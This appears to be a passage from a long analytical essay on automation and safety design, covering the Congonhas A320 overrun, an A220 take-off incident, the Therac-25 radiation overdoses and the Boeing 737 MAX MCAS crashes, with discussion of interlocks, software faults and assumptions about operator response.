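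The crew had selected automatic braking at 3.0 m/s², but an early causal analysis, *Runway Overrun at Sao Paulo-Congonhas, 2007-07-17* (Sieker, 2007), puts the actual deceleration at 1.26 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v at a steady deceleration a is v²/2a. From 140 knots (72 m/s), that gives about 860 m at the selected rate and about 2,060 m at the actual one. Only 1,880 m of runway was available, including the stretch the aircraft flew over before touching down. The aircraft left the runway, crossed a main road and hit a building at almost 100 knots. All 187 people on board and 12 people on the ground died.

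The co-pilot called out that the spoilers had not deployed. Neither pilot connected this with the position of the right thrust lever, and CENIPA thought it highly probable that they blamed the wet runway for the poor braking.

### Why the lever stayed forward

CENIPA could not settle this. One possibility was a mechanical fault between the lever and its sensors that kept the signal at climb while the lever moved. Investigators could not rule that out from the wreckage, but the manufacturer put the chance of such a failure at the moment of landing below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour.

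De Camargo considers a pilot error more likely, and the history of the procedure supports him. Under the old procedure for landing with one reverser locked out, the pilot pulled both levers to idle and then moved only the lever for the working reverser into reverse. Some pilots had moved only one lever throughout, so months before the accident Airbus simplified the procedure to have pilots move both levers into reverse, as in any other landing. FlightGlobal reported shortly after the accident that Airbus was also rewording its equipment list to say "select BOTH thrust levers", to reduce the differences from a normal landing.

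The new procedure added up to 55 m to the calculated landing distance on a contaminated runway. This crew had followed it exactly on the previous leg. At Congonhas, where pilots had been complaining about a slippery runway for two days, the commander may have gone back to the old procedure to save the 55 m and by mistake left the right lever where it was. De Camargo puts the estimated stopping distance on a wet runway without reversers at 1,332 m, which would have left over 500 m to spare. The commander's motive is conjecture, but some TAM pilots told investigators that they preferred the old procedure, and the flight recorder showed that crews had landed this aircraft in five different ways since the reverser was locked out.

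### The earlier cases

By 2007 there was good reason to expect the error. A320s had overrun the runway at Bacolod in the Philippines in 1998 and at Taipei in 2004 after pilots left one thrust lever at climb. The FAA counted at least three such accidents and incidents with a locked-out reverser, including Congonhas. *Thrust Reversers*, a guidance page for flight crews, also lists a case from August 2002 involving an America West A320 with an inoperative left reverser, but under uneven reverser deployment, a related problem.

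A locked-out reverser makes the deviation more likely because it gives the pilot a reason to treat the two levers differently. The deviation is extremely rare across all A320 landings, but it must be far more common among landings with one reverser out, and a fleet-wide average would hide this.

After Taipei, Taiwan's investigators asked Airbus to review when the "RETARD" call stops, according to a contributor to *TAM A320 crash at Congonhas, Brazil* (2007), a thread on a pilots' forum. At Congonhas the call sounded three times and stopped while the right lever was still at climb. Airbus responded to the Taiwanese request with new software for the flight warning computer, version H2F3. If either lever was above idle during the landing roll, the cockpit display would name the engine and show that its lever was too far forward.

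### Whether the warning was mandatory

The aircraft did not have H2F3. According to *A320, São Paulo Congonhas Brazil, 2007*, a detailed summary of the Brazilian report on the safety site SKYbrary, Airbus offered H2F3 to owners of existing aircraft through a service bulletin. Airlines may ignore a service bulletin unless a regulator mandates it. No regulator had mandated this one, and TAM did not adopt it voluntarily.

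CENIPA then tried the software in a simulator and concluded that it would have let the crew find and correct the problem in time. Pilots in a test expect something to go wrong, so the result probably overstates the warning's benefit somewhat. Still, the co-pilot had already noticed the missing spoilers, and the message would have supplied the one fact the crew lacked. The warning would have helped less if the cause was a mechanical fault, because the crew would have looked down and found the lever at idle.

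EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2011-0001* (2011) made a later version of the software, H2F5, compulsory and gave airlines 48 months to install it. H2F5 had what Airbus called "Enhanced RETARD" logic. The versions to be replaced included H2F3. The directive also covers a second error, in which a pilot pushes one lever too far forward when bringing it out of reverse after landing.

The US regulator, the FAA, followed with *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2012), which gave airlines until April 2016, almost nine years after the accident, to make the change. The directive covered about 729 aircraft. The FAA estimated the new work at four hours and $340 per aircraft, with no charge for parts, so cost can hardly explain the delay. French regulators had also ordered airlines to replace earlier versions of the same computer, which set a precedent for mandating such a change.

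Procedures changed much faster. In January 2008 Airbus told pilots that if the spoilers stayed down, they should check that both levers were at idle or reverse, set both to maximum reverse and press the brakes fully. Setting both levers to reverse makes R₁ and R₂ true, which satisfies the spoiler logic even if the crew forgot to arm the spoilers.

CENIPA had also asked Airbus to consider whether pilots should check that the spoilers have risen before selecting reverse. If the spoilers were still down, the crew could take off again. Airbus's January text keeps the usual order, in which pilots select reverse at touchdown and then check the spoilers, so they have already committed to stopping when they learn whether the spoilers work.

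### An A220 with too little thrust

The same kind of logic caused the opposite failure on an Airbus A220 leaving Porto for Geneva with 41 passengers on 15 July 2018, when the spoilers rose during take-off. The Swiss accident investigation board (STSB) describes the incident in *Safety recommendation no. 552* (2020). The pilot pushed the levers forward, expecting the automatic throttle to engage and set take-off power, but the levers reached only 20.6° and the system did not engage. The spoilers rose as the wheels passed 60 knots, as the designers had intended for an aircraft moving fast on the ground with its levers low.

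The crew noticed the low power between 90 and 100 knots and pushed the levers further. The spoilers retracted once the levers passed 23°. The aircraft needed 1.5 times the calculated distance to take off, with about 1,000 m of runway left. On a short runway, this could have been very serious.

The STSB asked that the spoilers not deploy automatically during a take-off with too little power. Airbus Canada, which makes the A220, first improved its training and added a callout to confirm that the automatic throttle had engaged. It then studied the spoiler logic and lowered the highest lever angle at which the spoilers can deploy, to "limit exposure at takeoff under improper thrust settings". It issued the new software in July 2024, and Transport Canada made it mandatory. As of January 2025, new alerts for a badly placed lever were still to come.

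### Moving the threshold

On both aircraft the designers infer from a lever angle whether the pilot wants to stop or fly. Call the threshold T. While the aircraft is moving fast on the ground, there are four cases:

| | Lever below T | Lever above T |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot wants to stop | Spoilers rise, correctly | Spoilers stay down (Congonhas) |
| Pilot wants to fly | Spoilers rise during take-off (Porto) | Spoilers stay down, correctly |

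Lowering T protects more pilots who set too little take-off power, but it also stops the spoilers from deploying for any pilot who lands with a lever between the new threshold and the old one. Raising T does the reverse. No value of T prevents both errors as long as pilots sometimes leave the levers at the same angle for opposite purposes.

The trade-off can still be worthwhile if pilots almost always have the levers at idle when landing, because a lower threshold then has very little downside. Airbus Canada concluded that it could make the change without harming the logic's other protective functions. But that conclusion depends on where pilots actually leave the levers, so the change is a patch.

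A threshold above the climb position would have raised the A320's spoilers at Congonhas. The idea has some merit, because the take-off settings are further forward still. But both thrust levers normally sit at climb during the approach. If an aircraft touched down lightly and bounced before the pilot had pulled them back, the spoilers could rise just as it left the ground again.

The best argument for keeping the interlock is that pilots push the thrust levers forward when they intend to fly, and a crew going around after touchdown needs the spoilers down. Airbus responded to the accident by improving the warnings and restating the standard landing procedure, which deploys the spoilers when pilots follow it. The stated purpose of its 2008 manual revision was to emphasise the importance of that procedure.

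De Camargo objects that the logic gave one lever priority over everything else, even though the wheels were on the ground, the spoilers were armed, the other lever was in reverse and the pilots were braking as hard as they could. Nothing guarded against a lever left forward by accident, though Airbus knew that pilots had done it before. He argues that without H2F3 the aircraft broke a certification rule requiring aircraft to warn of unsafe conditions and to be designed to minimise crew error. Brazil had certified the A320 under that rule, so his reading is open to dispute, but his point that Airbus knew of earlier cases is hard to rebut.

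CENIPA recommended that Airbus change the logic to account for the crew's "clear intention" to land, even with a lever in the wrong place. The spoilers could, for example, rise when the aircraft is on the ground and either lever is in reverse. That would have worked at Congonhas under both explanations of the stuck signal, and a pilot going around would cancel the spoiler command by pushing both levers forward. The logic would have to handle bounces carefully, since the two levers may have moved slightly out of step at Copenhagen. When EASA required the new warning in 2011, the A320's spoilers still needed both levers at idle or reverse.

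## The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Unlike the systems in the landing incidents, whose logic mostly worked as its designers intended, it also had programming errors. These did harm only when an operator typed quickly enough or pressed a button at the wrong moment. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the US and Canada, three of whom died from the overdose or its complications.

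Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They could not get details of how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), developed and checked its software, so they had to infer much of this.

### Two beams and a turntable

A medical linear accelerator treats tumours by speeding up electrons, which can treat shallow tissue directly. To reach deeper tissue, the machine fires the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens out the beam. The filter absorbs so much of the beam that X-ray mode needs about 100 times the electron current of electron mode. On the Therac-25, a turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode.

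| Turntable position | Equipment in the beam path | Intended beam |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | Magnets that spread the beam by scanning it; a chamber that measures the dose | 5 to 25 million electron volts, low current |
| X-ray | Target, filter and dose chamber | 25 million electron volts, about 100 times the current |
| Field light | Mirror and lamp, for lining up the patient | None |

If the machine produced the X-ray current while the target and filter were out of the way, the patient received a concentrated electron beam. The software had to prevent this, using three small switches that indicated the turntable's position.

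The Therac-20, an earlier model that AECL built with the French company CGR, could work without its computer, which the makers had added for convenience. It kept its mechanical interlocks and separate circuits for monitoring the electron beam. On the Therac-25, AECL moved many of these checks into software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware. Its safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹ without justifying the figure.

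### Eight seconds at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to the upper back. (The rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation.) The operator was experienced and typed quickly. She entered "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays, and went back to correct it. AECL's explanation of the fault leaves some questions open, but Leveson and Turner give the sequence roughly as follows:

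1. The operator enters the prescription with mode "x" and reaches the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard program marks the entry as complete.
2. The data-entry program loads the beam settings for X-rays and starts to set several bending magnets one after another, which takes about eight seconds in all.
3. The operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e", and presses return several times to get back to the command line.
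4. Another program, running at the same time, reads the new mode and sends the turntable to the electron position.
5. The data-entry program does not notice the edit. It finishes with the magnets, finds the entry marked complete and moves on, with the X-ray settings still loaded.
6. No part of the software compares the beam settings with the turntable position. The screen shows the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready".

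The programmer had foreseen that someone might edit the prescription during step 2. A delay routine, which ran once for each magnet, checked for edits and was supposed to stop the magnet setting if it found one. But it checked only while a flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run, so it missed edits made while the later magnets were being set. Because of this mistake, the patient's safety depended on no operator making a correction and returning to the command line within those eight seconds, an assumption that probably nobody had considered.

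The operator turned the beam on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. The reading was low because the true dose had overwhelmed the measuring chamber. She pressed "P" for "proceed", and the machine fired again, hitting the patient as he was getting up to find help. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know he was hurt until he pounded on the door. He died five months after the accident. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in under a second to an area about a centimetre across.

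On 11 April the same operator made the same correction while treating a man with skin cancer on his face. The machine stopped with the same message, and the patient died three weeks later.

### Why slower testers found nothing

After the first Tyler accident, two AECL engineers ran the machine for a day without producing a Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an outside firm found none. The hospital started using the machine again on 7 April, four days before the second accident.

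The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, and they found that the malfunction depended on the speed of the edit. Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough to cause it at will. An AECL engineer who tried the next day also failed until Hager told him to go faster.

Even testers who knew the machine's electronics well were slower at the keyboard than someone who had entered prescriptions every day. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but clarified under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Hours of use are weak evidence of safety if nobody edits quickly during them. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident there. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book on software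 safety, that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

AECL had also made data entry faster. Operators had complained before the first installation that typing in the treatment plan took too long, so the company let them copy existing values by pressing return. The change was reasonable, but it meant that an operator could correct one field and run through the others in a few seconds.

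### The proceed key

The software could stop a treatment with a "suspend", which required a full reset, or a "pause", after which the operator could resume by pressing the "P" key. The operator could do this up to five times before the machine forced a reset. Many faults that involved the dose produced only a pause.

The messages did little to help operators tell a dangerous fault from a nuisance. Some consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. At Tyler, a sheet on the side of the machine described number 54 as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low.

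Operators saw such messages constantly. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, all attributed to underdoses. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. When the screen showed 6 units out of 202, pressing "P" to deliver the rest was the normal response. Bainbridge's warnings about monitoring mostly concern people whose attention lapses because nothing happens. The Therac-25 operators were attentive and responded promptly, but they had learned the wrong response from months of harmless stops.

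Replacing the pause with a suspend would have helped only partly, because at Tyler the first shot had already delivered a massive overdose before the operator could press anything.

### From the microswitch to the cursor key

AECL made its first fix before the Tyler accidents, in response to one in Hamilton, Ontario. On 26 July 1985 the machine there stopped five times while showing "no dose", and the operator pressed "P" after each of the first four stops. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected one of the turntable's microswitches. It changed how the switches encoded the turntable's position, so that the computer could still identify the position if any one switch failed, and had the software track the turntable's movement.

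AECL then told hospitals that the hazard analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL got the figure by combining the failure probability of a microswitch, typically about 10⁻⁵, with the other interlocks. If an accident now needs a second, independent failure with that probability, the calculated risk falls by that factor, but only for accidents caused by the switch. If software had accounted for even 1% of the original risk, the total could have fallen by a factor of 100 at most. AECL also admitted in its final report that it could only suspect the cause.

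The claim that the new switch logic had improved the machine also did harm. In December 1985, a patient at Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment on a machine with this logic. The hospital's physicist later wrote that staff had not believed the patient was overdosed because of the claimed improvement. AECL also wrote to the hospital that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the injury.

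In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended that AECL fit a potentiometer, a sensor that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November, Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent check and for dose-rate faults to suspend treatment. AECL did not fit the sensor at that stage, and only cut the permitted number of "proceed" presses from five to three.

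After the second Tyler accident, AECL wrote to every user on 15 April 1986. It told hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open, which meant operators who made a mistake had to re-enter the whole prescription. Taping the contacts was a stronger safeguard than an instruction alone because it stopped operators from using the key out of habit. But AECL described neither the defect nor the danger in the letter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, objected that the letter gave no reason for disabling the key, and ordered AECL to notify users again.

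AECL next corrected the software so that it would clear the flag only after setting all the magnets, and added a variable to show when the cursor had left the command line. AECL included the correction in a plan it sent to the FDA in June 1986, along with a proposed circuit to shut off the beam independently of the software after a single high pulse. Negotiations over the plan were still going on in January 1987, and hospitals did not yet have the changes.

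### The counter at Yakima

On 17 January 1987 a patient at the same Yakima hospital was due to receive 86 rads, including two small exposures to check position on film. After these exposures, the operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to line up the patient. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the X-ray position.

While the machine was preparing for treatment, a set-up program ran several hundred times and added 1 to a variable on each pass. A second program checked the turntable only when the variable was not zero. The variable was one byte long and could hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the second program skipped the check.

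The operator gave the command at such a moment. The software turned on the full 25-million-volt beam with the mirror in its path and no target. The machine paused after five or six seconds, and the operator pressed "P". AECL estimated that each attempt delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications of the overdose.

The operator had done nothing unusual, and no instruction about typing speed or the cursor key could have helped him. AECL corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero number on every pass, so that it could never roll over.

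### Independent hardware

In February 1987 AECL announced corrections for both faults and added hardware protection, including the single-pulse circuit, a potentiometer on the turntable and a hardware turntable interlock. The FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment until the company had made the machine safe, and the recommendation lasted until August.

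The final plan of July 1987 prevented the beam from starting while the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions. It also made every fault in the dose system suspend treatment and replaced the cryptic messages. The fix was mainly structural, because the new hardware checked the turntable and the beam regardless of what the operator had typed or when.

However, each device covered only part of the danger. By AECL's account, the turntable at Tyler was in the correct position for the corrected prescription, so a position check alone would not have stopped the beam, and the single-pulse circuit was the relevant protection. But that circuit relied on signals from the dose chambers, and there is no chamber in the beam when the turntable is in the field-light position, so the turntable interlock was probably more important at Yakima.

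### Does fixing each bug make the machine safe?

Leveson and Turner argue that designers can correct known bugs but should not rely on the corrections to make a machine safe. Complex software, they say, will almost always behave unexpectedly under some conditions, so designers should treat the whole program as one component that can fail, and make sure its failure cannot by itself cause an accident.

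The order of events supports them less than it seems to. The Yakima machine did not have the Tyler correction, so what happened there did not show that the correction was inadequate. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the planned hardware and software changes would have prevented the Yakima accident. He may have been right, though the FDA still thought the plan needed a turntable interlock. The microswitch change is better evidence, because the Yakima machine had had it since September 1985 and both Yakima overdoses came afterwards.

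The FDA's findings in early 1987 also support the argument. Its staff knew of two faults besides those at Tyler and Yakima. Pressing certain editing keys after the "beam on" command could start the beam, and a very low prescribed dose could make the software substitute other values without telling the operator. Checking a correction was also difficult. AECL's test data for the editing fix appeared to show that it didn't work, and the company then explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

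The Therac-20 is the best comparison because AECL reused some of its routines in the Therac-25, and both machines had the editing bug. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class started, then not at all for months. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the failures to students' odd ways of editing prescriptions. The same kind of deviation had killed two patients at Tyler, but the Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so in Chicago it only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

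The Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in other ways, and the detailed evidence comes from one university. That evidence concerns only the editing bug, so it has little bearing on the Yakima fault. Still, the Therac-20's protective circuits directly explain why the bug was harmless on that machine, and they worked without anyone having predicted how students would type.

Because the protection kept people from being hurt, the blown fuses looked like a nuisance, and nobody traced them to a software bug until after the deaths at Tyler. Even an earlier diagnosis might not have helped Therac-25 users, since AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. A hardware backup is more useful as a warning if someone investigates each time it operates.

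Leveson and Turner (1993) list no overdose after January 1987, which is consistent with the hardware having worked. But only 11 machines had been installed, and the hardware was added along with software corrections and clearer messages, so the absence of accidents cannot show which change mattered most. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain that AECL had found every software problem, but he was confident that the added safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

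### What has changed since

One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions, and left little documentation. Several programs shared variables without proper synchronisation. We therefore cannot infer from this case how often a modern team with better languages, automated tests and independent review would make or miss such errors.

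The Therac-25 case is also unusual among software accidents. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, calls some of the machine's programming practices obsolete and maintains that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, where the program meets its specification but the specification is wrong. Better coding would not prevent those accidents. Leveson, who later developed her own hazard-analysis method, also reports that designers still replace hardware interlocks with software and still expect operators to catch errors they cannot detect. She bases this on 30 years of investigations and design reviews but gives no counts, so her expert testimony supports the claim that these practices persist but doesn't show how common they are.

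## The Boeing 737 MAX and the expected pilot response

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes an automatic function kept pushing the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had considered that this function might act when it shouldn't, and rated the danger as moderate because it expected pilots to recognise the problem quickly and stop it.

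*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines how Boeing arrived at that rating. Its account of the flights comes from the preliminary accident reports.

### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. In Boeing's tests, these engines tended to pitch the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. To counter this, Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots move the same surface to *trim* the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the control column.

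In the original design, the rule was roughly:

N = M ∧ F ∧ (α > α₀)

MCAS trimmed the nose down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS did not compare them, so a high reading from one was enough to meet the last condition.

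Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If α was still above the threshold five seconds after they finished trimming, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. Repeating the command made sense if the angle really was too high, but with a faulty sensor the condition stayed true indefinitely, and each correction by the pilot only started another five-second wait. To end the cycle, the crew had to make M or F false, for example by extending the flaps, or disconnect the trim motor with two cutout switches and trim by hand.

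### Four assumptions about pilots

Boeing told the NTSB that its assessment included these four assumptions:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce any extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
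- Crews follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and these assumptions were consistent with US rules and guidance. The certification rule for such systems requires that pilots can initially counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength. The third assumption comes almost word for word from the FAA's flight test guide. According to the guide, a heavy force won't last "for any significant duration" because pilots will trim it away at once.

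Boeing concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trim from MCAS as a *runaway stabiliser*, a known emergency. The procedure is to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, set the cutout switches and trim by hand. But on the accident flights, MCAS moved the stabiliser for only about ten seconds before stopping, and the aircraft responded normally when the pilots trimmed back. A pilot could easily take this for a nuisance that ordinary trimming was keeping under control.

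### How the expected response set the engineering standard

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) was the guidance in force when Boeing assessed the MAX. It let a manufacturer count on correct action by the crew in its safety assessment if they had time to act, could do so without neglecting other safety tasks, and needed no exceptional skill or strength. The FAA did not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error, so the guidance effectively treated the crew as certain to perform any reasonable task.

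The credit matters because it can lower a failure's hazard classification. Boeing used four grades: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The 1988 guidance had one broad probability range for everything between minor and catastrophic, though more severe failures within it were expected to be less likely. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced it, gives a probability limit for each grade. The last column below applies these limits to an imaginary fleet that flies a million hours a year.

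| Classification | Effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour | Failures in the fleet at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | About 10⁻⁵ | Ten a year |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too busy to be relied on | About 10⁻⁷ | One in ten years |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | One in a thousand years |

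A failure rated major is allowed to occur 100 times as often as one rated hazardous, and 10,000 times as often as one rated catastrophic. Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major, even when MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could.

Suppose that an angle-of-attack sensor reads falsely high once in a million flight hours, an invented figure. That rate is ten times lower than the limit for a major failure, but ten times higher than the hazardous limit and 1,000 times higher than the catastrophic limit. If MCAS needed both sensors to read high, and they failed independently, the probability of both failing in the same hour would be 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹², which meets every limit. Real sensors can share a cause of failure, such as ice, so the true probability would be higher. The FAA also does not accept a design in which a single failure can be catastrophic, with very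 narrow exceptions. A catastrophic rating would have made it very hard to justify an MCAS that one bad sensor could trigger.

The same arithmetic also gives the highest acceptable rate of crew error. If a failure occurs at the major limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour and destroys the aircraft whenever the crew respond wrongly, at most one crew in 10,000 can respond wrongly without the risk of a crash exceeding 10⁻⁹ per hour. Nobody had to state or justify that figure, because the guidance did not require a probability of crew error.

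MCAS misfired on three flights that the NTSB describes, and two of them crashed. If one crew in 10,000 failed, the chance of two or more failures in three flights would be about 3 in 100 million. Three flights are too few to estimate the rate, and harmless misfires are less likely to be discovered than crashes. But at a rate of one in 10,000, two failures would be expected only after about 20,000 misfires, and an airline fleet could hardly have had that many without anyone noticing.

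### The simulator tests

A failure counts as hazardous if it leaves the crew too busy to do their tasks reliably. To choose between "major" and "hazardous", Boeing therefore asked pilots in an engineering flight simulator to judge how busy this failure would make a crew.

The testers moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose going down. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor because, it told the NTSB, it wanted to study the response to the movement, whatever the cause.

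On the real flights, the faulty sensor also triggered the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit didn't match. The simulator pilots faced none of these effects, and the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed didn't cover them. When Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016 to improve handling at low speeds, pilots evaluated it again in a motion simulator, and the classification stayed the same.

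Testing the movement by itself has some merit, because the result applies to causes nobody has thought of. But the test is unreliable when the cause also changes what the pilots see, hear and feel. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

### What the three crews did

The earlier Lion Air crew flew the accident aircraft on the flight before the crash. The left sensor read about 20° higher than the right, and the stick shaker ran from take-off to landing. The pilots countered several nose-down movements with the trim switches before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor, reconnected it, and disconnected it again when the problem returned almost immediately. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing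 altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and finished the flight on manual trim.

On 29 October 2018 a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air Flight 610, with the same 20° disagreement. They asked a controller for their altitude and speed because their own instruments conflicted. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which removed one of the conditions MCAS needed, but they had no way of knowing that. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but not fully towards the end. All 189 people on board died.

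Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that changed only the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the right sensor's. MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain partly countered it. He fully countered the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. They then had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The data include two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the switches were probably no longer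 at cutout. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

None of the crews, including the one that landed safely, carried out the runaway stabiliser procedure at the first nose-down movement, as Boeing had assumed they would. Two crews used the cutout switches but seem to have reconnected the motor afterwards. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight may have been checking whether the fault had gone. The Ethiopian crew probably wanted electric trim to relieve the load on the column.

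### Was it mainly the crews and the airlines?

Some pilots and commentators have argued that well-trained crews would have survived both flights. 737 pilots learn the runaway stabiliser procedure by heart, and the earlier Lion Air crew eventually used it. The Ethiopian crew flew four months after the FAA's directive described the fault and the remedy. In comments on Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, the US investigators said that the crew's handling of trim and thrust was among the causes.

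Airline practice also mattered. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight reported the airspeed and altitude alerts to an engineer after landing, but the aircraft took off again with the same false reading. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing’s 737 MAX*, his testimony to the US Senate as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) noted that Indonesia's final report repeated the NTSB's seven recommendations and added 25 more, addressed to seven organisations including Lion Air and Boeing.

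The NTSB's 2019 report does not refute any of this. Robert Sumwalt said in an NTSB press release (2019) that the report "does not analyze the actions of the pilots", which was a matter for the countries investigating the crashes.

But the design had to be safe with the pilots airlines actually employ. If many of them were less well trained than Boeing expected, its assumptions were wrong for a large part of its market. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so neither Lion Air crew could have trained for it. And the assumption that pilots need no specific procedure is in some tension with the argument that these pilots crashed because they didn't follow one.

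The Ethiopian flight is a limited test of what better instructions can achieve. The directive was in force and the crew apparently used the switches it named, but the aircraft was still out of trim when they did. Better flying or better maintenance would probably have saved at least one of the aircraft, but one bad sensor could still have started the sequence on any MAX, with any crew.

### The 2020 redesign, item by item

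The FAA approved changes to the MAX's design and to pilot training in November 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, and US airlines could then fly the plane again. The table sorts the main changes by how much they still depend on the pilot.

| Change | What safety still depends on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5° | Nothing from the pilot, unless both sensors are wrong together | Structural fix |
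| MCAS acts only once for each period of high angle of attack | The pilot counters one movement | Structural fix |
| A limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser | The pilot pulls back on the column, which is always enough to control the nose | Structural fix |
| The two flight control computers cross-check trim commands and stop a faulty one | Nothing from the pilot, if the check works | Structural fix |
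| A working alert on every aircraft when the two sensors disagree | The pilot notices and interprets it | Patch |
| Revised checklists, including the one for a runaway stabiliser | The pilot picks the right one and follows it | Patch |
| Simulator training for MAX pilots | The pilot remembers it under stress | Patch |

The FAA also had airlines re-route some of the stabiliser's wiring and test the angle-of-attack sensors, which dealt with hardware faults.

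The sensors disagreed by 20° and 59° on the two accident flights, far above the 5.5° threshold, so the redesigned MCAS would have stayed off on both. If both sensors gave the same false reading, MCAS would still be limited in how often it could activate and how far it could move the stabiliser. Those limits rely on the pilot pulling back when the aircraft's nose drops, which is a much safer assumption than expecting the pilot to diagnose the fault and carry out a memorised procedure within seconds.

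However, a false reading can still set off the stick shaker and the disagreement alerts. The redesign made them less dangerous by removing the nose-down trim that accompanied them, but a crew might have to sort out several alerts at once.

### Seven recommendations

Fixing the MAX did not fix the method that had approved it. The joint study that the FAA and industry published in 2002 had already found that there was no way to evaluate the probability of human error in operating a particular design, and that the qualitative methods were not very satisfactory. In September 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to:

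1. Have Boeing reassess the MAX, considering every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where needed.
2. Require the same for all other airliners with US certification.
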